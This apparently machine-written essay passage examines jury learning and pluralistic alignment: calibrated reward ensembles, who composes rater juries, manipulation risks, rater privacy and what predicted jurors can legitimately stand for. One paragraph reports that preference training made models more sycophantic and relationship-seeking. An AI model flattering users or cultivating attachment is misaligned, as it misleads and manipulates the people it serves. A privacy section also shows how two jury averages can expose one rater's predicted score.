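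Fitting a low-rank model requires knowing which choices came from the same person, and many datasets don't include that. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models from vote shares alone. The models have weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that score one response above the other equals the share of people who prefer that response.

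Suppose 70% of raters prefer response a to response b. A single reward model must favour one response, which amounts to predicting 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09. Three models with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can match the 70% exactly if only the first two prefer a. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the number of raters.

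The method builds a set of models one at a time, training each new model on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to predict. In tests on four datasets, three of them with human raters, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one side, and the gains faded after about six. The method needs no rater identifiers, so it protects the raters' privacy and would let a developer use data whose owners removed the identifiers.

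The drawback is that nobody can say whom each model represents. Suppose raters split evenly between a and b on one question, and between c and d on another. The people who prefer a might also prefer c, or they might prefer d. If one model prefers a and c and the other prefers b and d, the two match both splits perfectly. They match equally well if one prefers a and d and the other prefers b and c, so vote shares can't show which pair is right. A forum could not reserve six seats for women in such a set, because no model in it stands for women or any other known group.

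This also limits the choice of voting rule. Borda count and Copeland's method need only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair, so a calibrated set would pick the same winner as the raters. Plurality and instant runoff depend on people's first choices among all the candidates. Halpern and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons cannot recover these first choices, so two calibrated sets could elect different responses under these rules.

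### Voting on every response, or training on the verdicts

A developer can hold the jury's vote each time a user asks something, as Freedman does. The jurors add very little computation, because thirty jurors with six weights each are 180 numbers and the shared functions have to score each candidate only once. Most of the extra computation comes from writing ten responses instead of one. The developer can change the jury or the voting rule the same day, and can show how each juror ranked the candidates. But the vote can only choose among responses the language model has written, so if all ten are poor, the winner will be too.

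The alternative is to use the jury's verdicts as training data. The developer has the jury compare many pairs of responses, then trains the language model to write responses like the ones the jury preferred. After that, the model needs to write only one response per prompt, and training can also improve the responses it writes. But the jury's composition is built into the model, so changing even one seat means retraining it.

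Training without a jury also involves a voting rule. Freedman cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, implicitly ranks responses by Borda count. Borda count would favour the compromise in the example about women's rights.

If a jury averages its members' rewards instead of voting, low-rank jurors reduce to something very simple. The average of n personal rewards is

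(1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ · R(x, y) = w̄ · R(x, y)

where w̄ is the jury's average list of weights. The whole jury then behaves like one person with average tastes, and a developer could train on that single reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people who choose very consistently get larger weights than people who hesitate, so the average gives them more influence. Ranking removes this advantage, because each juror gets one ballot.

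Freedman expects, but did not test, that a diverse jury would be harder to exploit than a single reward model, since a language model's responses would have to score well with many jurors at once. That seems right for errors in one juror's weights. But all the jurors rely on the same shared functions, so if one function scores confident nonsense as detailed, every juror who values detail will overrate it.

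Training on preferences can also reinforce traits that appeal in a short test but may serve people badly over months. The most direct evidence from people comes from *PRISM-X* (2026), in which participants who didn't know which model they were judging consistently preferred models trained on PRISM's comparisons. The same training made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A jury would have this problem too, because its members' weights come from the same quick choices. If the jury only votes on candidate responses, the chosen response can be no more flattering than the model's most flattering candidate, whereas training the model on the jury's verdicts teaches it to flatter more.

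## Who chooses the jury, and whether this only moves the weighting decision

Whoever runs a jury learning system still has to decide how many seats each kind of rater gets. In the only study of people making that decision, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities and paid each $40 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes. Seventeen moderated on Discord, five on Reddit and two on Twitch, with some overlap.

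The moderators imagined a platform called YourPlatform that planned to rely heavily on an algorithm to moderate comments. Each saw one of five sets of sample comments, then filled twelve jury seats by picking a gender, a race and a political affiliation for the jurors. Two moderators used "Other" to mean "anyone" rather than people who describe themselves as "Other", so the researchers analysed only the juries of the remaining 16.

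Gordon and colleagues compared the moderators' juries with what they call the implicit jury, the average make-up of the raters behind each comment in the dataset. The implicit jury was 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, or about nine seats in twelve. They also had 31.5 times as many non-binary members, but the starting share was very small. In the sample of this data that Orlikowski and colleagues used, 23 of 5,002 raters were non-binary, and 31.5 times that share is about 14%, or fewer than two seats. The shares of liberals and conservatives were nearly the same in both.

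These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. Most of the reversals were on divisive comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time for comments where the juries reversed the classifier's decision, and 37.2% of the time for the other comments.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators wrote that they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Asked why some groups got more voice than others, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge and six mentioned past harm or marginalisation. Three favoured groups that they expected to recognise what other groups would find toxic. Six expected their jury to rate more comments as toxic.

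### What the 13.6% can support

The sixteen participants were a small sample, all under 35 and mostly white. None of them had to face the consequences of the verdicts or explain them to an angry user.

The form probably influenced the juries too. It listed seven options for race, and the average jury used 5.7 of them. Splitting the seats equally among seven options gives 86% to non-white jurors, while splitting them among four gives 75%. When most participants say they want equal representation, whoever writes the list of options partly decides the jury's racial makeup.

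The 13.6% also includes the effects of both the moderators' choice of jury and the switch from an ordinary classifier to jury learning. The two models give different predictions even for the same raters, so some decisions would have changed even if the jury had matched the dataset exactly. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would have had to compare the moderators' juries with a jury in the dataset's proportions, using the same network. The changes fell on divisive comments, which is unsurprising because those tend to lie close to the cut-off, where any change of model or jury can reverse the decision.

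The chance selection of raters has a comparable effect on the labels themselves. Gordon told a student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, that something like 40% of the labels would flip if a different random set of people had rated the comments (*Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation*, 2022). If he meant this dataset, the figure looks slightly high. Two single raters disagree 35.9% of the time at the cut-off that Gordon and colleagues use, and the majority label of five raters can't flip more often than that. The flip rate would be lowest, at about 16%, if every comment divided raters to the same degree. Even 16% is more than the moderators' deliberate choices changed, although a classifier trained on thousands of comments averages out much of this chance variation.

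### What the jurors are there to do

A moderator who picks jurors for their experience and one who picks them for fairness may choose the same people, but for different jobs. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three such jobs. Raters can extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about the community's opinion. Or they can have the authority to decide, so that their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is "right".

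| Job of the jury | Who should sit on it | When the developer may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Whenever the developer disagrees |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | When there is better evidence |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | When there is better evidence, such as a larger poll |
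| Exercise authority | A random or representative group of those affected | Rarely, and only within limits set beforehand |

Coyne's example of the first job is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if raters stand in for the researchers, but it would be self-defeating in a project meant to find out what the public thinks, because it would exclude people whose views the researchers didn't already share.

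The verdict can depend on the jury's purpose. In an earlier example, LGBTQ+ raters would score a comment 1.4 on average and other raters 0.8. Suppose a tenth of a forum's members are LGBTQ+. If the forum wants to know what its members think, it should weight the groups by their share of the membership, which gives 0.86, or "not toxic". If it wants to know whether the comment hurts LGBTQ+ people, it might give them eight of the twelve seats, because they are more likely to recognise the harm. The average is then 1.2, or "toxic". Both verdicts use the same model predictions, and they don't contradict each other because they answer different questions.

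When jurors supply evidence about a fact, adding more of them normally helps. If each person independently gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it depends on the jurors' errors being independent. Predicted jurors all come from one network and share its errors, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred people would.

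Coyne classifies jury learning as a case of authority because its inventors ask whose voice should count. That seems only half right. On Coyne's own account, raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. In jury learning, a practitioner may choose any jurors and need not follow their verdict. The moderators who chose jurors for their experience were looking for evidence. A practitioner who adjusts the seats until the verdicts "make sense" is extending their own judgment.

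Coyne argues that a jury can both supply evidence and hold authority, just as people may accept a court jury's verdict because juries tend to find the truth and because nobody handpicked the jurors. A jury can't combine authority with extension, because a group that the developer selects for agreement can't also be independent of the developer. Coyne recommends extension for setting a chatbot's tone, evidence of community standards for judging offensiveness, experts for medication doses and authority for political controversies. Toxicity fits this scheme awkwardly because it is partly offence, which a poll of the community can measure, and partly harm to particular people, which a poll can miss.

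### Five possible choosers

By default, the developer chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues consider practitioners responsible for stating explicitly whose voices a classifier reflects. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products communicate, and that when a developer keeps the decision, it is clear who is to blame for it. The obvious objection is that a few employees then decide what millions of people may say to each other.

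Moderators know their communities better than a distant company does, and the study suggests that they take the task seriously. But the study did not test whether community members agreed with the juries. Moderators also have a stake in the result, because a strict jury means fewer complaints about abuse and a lenient one means fewer about censorship. Gordon and colleagues describe a scenario in which the owner of a news-sharing site starts with a jury she chose herself, then invites members to test other compositions and agree on one. This process needs rules for who gets invited and what happens if they don't agree.

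People targeted by a comment have a different claim to seats on the jury. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that some people know more about a task than others, and some are affected more by a model's mistakes. They count lived experience as a form of expertise, and describe a spectrum of labeling practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Medical questions belong near the expert end, and the norms of a community near the democratic end. Giving targeted groups most of the seats moves a jury towards the expert end. It also lets a targeted group decide alone where criticism of that group becomes abuse. Members of a religious forum might find that reasonable, but the forum's critics would not.

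A developer can avoid choosing favourites by making the jury match the population. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One of its proposals resembles jury learning. The developer trains a model to predict ratings from a rater's features, creates a list of simulated raters whose features match those of everyone the system affects, and combines their predicted ratings with a stated rule. Because the features stay in the model, anyone with access to it can see how the groups count. The weak point is predicting how new raters would rate. In the language-model experiments described earlier, adding demographic descriptions of new raters barely improved on predictions made from the text alone.

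Proportional seats also leave small groups permanently outvoted. Coyne mentions a common defence of majority rule, that losers have reason to accept the result because they will be in the majority on some other question. A group that makes up a tenth of a forum and receives half of its insults can't expect to be in the majority on the comments that concern it most.

Random selection removes the chooser, and some philosophers defend it for choosing legislators. But in jury learning it changes little, because the median of 100 juries drawn at random from the rater pool is close to the pool's plain average. The weights are then those that the recruiters set, perhaps without thinking about it. To hold a meaningful lottery, a forum would have to draw from its own members and collect ratings from them. A single jury of twelve would also have a 28% chance of including nobody from a group that makes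 up a tenth of the members. Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, which use lotteries but keep the result representative. They also mention elected representatives, and a system in which people pass their feedback rights to somebody they trust.

### The argument that the decision has only moved

Majority voting already gives every group a number of seats, so jury learning replaces one set of weights with another. The implicit jury is 74% white. In a community that is 60% white, this gives each white member about 1.9 times the influence of each non-white member, if each rater is taken to stand in for members of the same group. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik similarly observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods combine many people's values, often implicitly.

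Besides allocating the jury's seats, people make nearly all the other decisions. The survey's designers choose which traits can be used to compose a jury, recruiters choose who is available to rate, and the practitioner chooses the cut-off. Xu and Jurgens would add the choice of model, because they consider how far to pool raters' data a moral as well as a technical decision.

Theory can't make these decisions for people. In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions unless one person's ranking always wins. Many rules are reasonable, but each fails at least one of these conditions. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), social choice also seems unable to settle deeper questions: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. *Designing Fiduciary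 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the view that choosing a combination rule is necessarily a moral choice by the designer.

Letting someone else choose the jury only raises the same questions again. If members vote on its composition, someone has to decide who counts as a member and which voting rule applies. Coyne faces the same problem when two values conflict and suggests asking again whether extension, evidence or authority should settle it, which is consistent but doesn't end the regress.

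Composed juries also face a democratic objection that majority voting avoids. Conitzer and colleagues describe a standard requirement called anonymity, under which the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. A plain majority of raters meets this requirement, but a jury with six LGBTQ+ seats does not, because each LGBTQ+ rater counts about five times as much as each of the others. Swapping two people's scores can therefore change the average. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this requirement should apply to AI. Some breaches seem easy to justify, such as giving doctors more weight on medical questions, but whoever breaches the requirement has to supply the justification.

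### What changes when the weights are visible

One jury gives equal seats to four racial groups, and another roughly follows their shares of the US population. Somebody could reasonably call either one diverse. Suppose the model predicts that a comment's average score would be 0.8 among white raters, 1.5 among Black raters, 1.0 among Hispanic raters and 0.9 among Asian raters.

| Jury | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Average | Verdict |
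|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.05 | toxic |
| Population shares | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | not toxic |

The ratings and the model cannot show which jury is right when one person thinks each group deserves an equal voice and the other thinks each resident does. On this point, the argument that jury learning only moves the weighting decision is correct.

But the two people now know exactly what they disagree about. On this comment, their dispute about fairness is over a single seat, because replacing one white juror with a Black juror would make the second jury's verdict "toxic" as well. If averages of individual juries have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 60% of the juries in the first row and 42% of those in the second would find the comment "toxic". Both people could see that the comment is a close call and might agree to send it to a human moderator. With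 an aggregated label they would see only "not toxic", since weighting the groups roughly as they appear in the toxicity data's test set gives 0.92.

If the platform in this example set the cut-off at 2, as Kumar and colleagues did in their analysis, no division of seats among these four groups could give an average verdict of "toxic", because even the strictest group averages 1.5. A platform that published its jury but not its cut-off would therefore be hiding the setting with more influence on the verdict.

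Making the weights visible matters because people can then object to them. Fleisig and colleagues argue that a boundary set by an undefined crowd average is hard to pinpoint and therefore hard to contest, even when it is demonstrably unfair. They also draw on the idea of retrievability from Bowker and Star's study of classification systems, which argues that a system should preserve the voices of the people who did the classifying so that others can revise it later. Jury learning makes such revision practical. If the raters' records survive, a platform can change its jury in an afternoon, whereas collecting new ratings could mean paying thousands of people again.

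Jury learning also changes when the weighting is decided. Recruiters fix the mix of raters before anyone knows which groups will disagree, and usually before anyone knows where the classifier will be used. The person who composes a jury can look at the disagreements first, which helps someone trying to rig the result as much as someone trying to be fair.

Different communities can also use different juries, so the equal-seats jury could serve one forum and the population jury another. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and eat at two restaurants when they can't agree on one. They note that splitting has drawbacks and doesn't work where a single decision must apply to everybody, as it might for a system that a national government uses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes alignment as partly a matter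 of establishing fair principles for including people's different values. A published jury gives people something definite to apply such principles to, but it doesn't supply the principles. Gordon's team told the Stanford newspaper in 2022 that it still hoped to develop an ethical framework for choosing a jury.

### Picking a jury for its answer

A manager can use the same tools that critics use to test a verdict to get the verdict they want. A platform that wanted to keep an important advertiser's post online could search for a counterfactual jury that clears the post, then adopt that jury. Seth Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats this as a general weakness of systems that follow society's combined views, because people can bias them by changing who counts. He thinks some manipulations may be good, so ethics is needed to distinguish the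 good ones from the bad, and governance is needed to act on the distinction.

People can also choose jurors who agree with them without meaning to. The three moderators who favoured groups that they expected to recognise toxic comments were not cheating. But people choosing a jury find it hard to tell whether they prefer a group because it understands the problem or because it will vote their way.

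The best protection is to fix the jury's composition before seeing any verdicts, or at least any on real users' posts. A platform can still try several juries on test comments, as long as it then commits to one for some period and applies it to everyone. If the jury depends on the topic, the platform also has to fix the rule that links topics to seats. It should also use the exact weighted average of the predictions or keep a record of the random draws. Otherwise, in a close case, it could redraw its 100 juries until it got the answer it wanted.

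*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that assessing people's values separately from combining them can prevent manipulation. Jury learning does this for the existing raters, who gave their scores before anyone chose a jury. But future raters who know they may become jurors could exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest 3 makes the average 5, while a 0 lowers it to 4. The median of the three scores would be 6 either way. Jury learning's median doesn't give this protection, because it is taken over juries, and each jury still averages its members' scores.

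Publishing a jury's composition helps only if the platform lists it seat by seat. Suppose the predicted averages for a comment are 1.6 for liberal women, 0.8 for conservative women, 0.9 for liberal men and 0.7 for conservative men. A jury of six liberal women and six conservative men averages 1.15 and finds the comment toxic. A jury of six conservative women and six liberal men averages 0.85 and finds it not toxic. The platform could truthfully describe either jury as half women and half men, half liberal and half conservative.

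Gordon and colleagues go further and propose that any organisation using a jury-based classifier should tell the people it affects how the jury is composed, and should let the public try other juries in an open copy of the tool. They compare the resulting debate to a Batson challenge. In American trials, lawyers can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. Since the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Batson v. Kentucky*, the other side can object that a removal was based on race, and the judge decides whether it was.

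The comparison with court juries is useful, but it fails in two places. American courts forbid lawyers to pick jurors by race, whereas a jury-learning practitioner may openly assign seats by race, so a challenger would have to dispute the number of seats rather than the use of race. Jury learning also has no judge, so a platform could ignore a user who showed that reassigning one seat would have saved their post. A challenge has force only if someone outside the team that composed the jury has the power to change the jury.

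A public copy of the tool would also let people who want to post abuse rewrite a comment until the predicted jury accepts it. Limiting the number of attempts, or letting the public test only old comments, would reduce this problem without hiding the jury's composition.

### Blaming the jury

Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking positions of its own and to escape blame for its decisions. They leave open who should compose the jury, when a new one is needed, which comments it should judge and how much weight its verdict should have relative to a human moderator's opinion. They also describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, which concerns the correctness of the process and not the fairness of the outcome. That description is hard to support while these questions remain open, because a process can hardly be correct if nobody has decided who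 runs it.

A company might say that an independent group of raters sets its rules, while selecting raters who agree with it and overruling them when they don't. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for passing one's own decisions through a technology to avoid responsibility for them. The judge and lawyers in a court can't choose twelve people they know will convict, but a platform that picks the pool, the seats and the cut-off can come close to doing so, and then tell the user that a jury of their peers made the decision.

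Gordon and colleagues reply that organisations remain responsible for what their classifiers decide. That principle is right, but applying it requires a way to check who made the decision. A platform could record who composed each jury, for what stated purpose, and how often staff overruled its verdicts. If staff overrule the jury whenever they dislike the result, the decisions are effectively theirs, and the platform should say so. That arrangement is acceptable, but a company could also give the jury more independence. Coyne notes that governments create agencies at arm's length, and a company could do the same by promising to follow a jury's verdicts even when it disagrees. The public could then hold the company to that promise.

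### The raters' privacy

Reserving jury seats for gay men or religious conservatives requires a record of which raters belong to those groups. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might recover such details, for example by linking the dataset to other records. Their interface displays a juror's recorded background next to the comments that person rated, so their aim of giving the public access to the tool conflicts with protecting raters' privacy.

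An attacker can work out one rater's predicted score from two jury averages. Suppose an open tool reports an exact average of 0.80 for twelve jurors from a large group. The attacker then changes one seat to require a combination of traits that only one rater has, and the average rises to 0.95. Multiplying the 0.15 increase by twelve puts this person's predicted score 1.8 points above the group's average, at 2.6. Even a tool that refuses to seat groups with too few raters can leak information, because the attacker can infer from a refusal roughly how many such people are in the pool.

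The usual protections are a minimum group size and differential privacy, a method that adds enough random noise to each result that one person's presence hardly affects it. Both affect small groups most. With scores from 0 to 4, one person can move the average of 20 people by up to 0.2 points, so hiding that person takes noise of roughly that size. In a group of 2,765, the noise can be more than a hundred times smaller. A platform that protects everyone equally therefore gives its least reliable results for the groups most likely to need reserved seats.

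The burden of supplying the data is uneven too. Fleisig and colleagues warn that asking minorities for more ratings may exploit them if the finished system doesn't serve them better. They suggest using methods that learn from less data and letting communities control what they contribute, as in the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty. Xu and Jurgens add that recording people under fixed demographic labels can misrepresent them and reinforce divisions between groups. For these reasons, a platform should collect only the traits it has a definite plan to use. This would limit how it could compose juries later, so it would lose some of the flexibility that jury learning is meant to provide.

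### Votes that nobody cast

If a platform tells a user that a jury of twelve, half of them Black, found a comment toxic, most people will imagine twelve people reading it. The jurors rated other comments, and a model predicted how they would rate this one, which none of them read. A predicted juror also can't abstain, resign, hear an argument or change their mind. Juries in American courts deliberate, but Gordon and colleagues say plainly that their system doesn't model deliberation.

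The toxicity scores record how toxic people found a comment, but the platform uses them to decide whether to remove it, which may be a different question. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the same material in two ways, for instance whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. People were less likely to say that someone had broken a rule than that the relevant features were present. If the same holds for comments, a jury's "toxic" votes overstate how many of its members would vote for removal. Coyne recommends telling raters how their answers will be used if those answers are supposed to carry authority, for example by asking whether a system should be able to produce a given output.

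For these reasons, a predicted jury can't consent for a group. Coyne's account of authority rests on representative selection and the developer's agreement to be bound, and a model's estimate of a Black rater's opinion provides neither. The estimate is at most evidence of what that rater would say, and a platform should describe it that way, for example by saying "our model estimates that most jurors would find this comment toxic".

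Some designs come closer to consent. Gordon and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, an earlier project in which the people affected by a decision each designed a model of their own beliefs, knowing it would be used to vote on their behalf. An algorithm then counted each model as one vote. A platform could do something similar by inviting its members to rate comments, showing them how the model predicts they would vote on new ones, and letting them correct it or withdraw.

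A platform could also leave the final decision on close cases to people. In the news site scenario, the owner ends up using her jury to choose which comments human moderators should see first. *Venire* (2024) describes a related system in which machine learning guides panel review in community moderation. Gordon and colleagues cite research suggesting that juries of a platform's own members can make contested decisions seem more legitimate to users.

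Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a day and the predicted juries are closely divided on 5% of them. At the pace of the toxicity survey, having twelve members judge each of those 500 comments would take about 65 hours of work in total, compared with 1,300 hours for all 10,000. Each vote would also give the model a new rating to learn from, made by a member who knew what the vote would decide.
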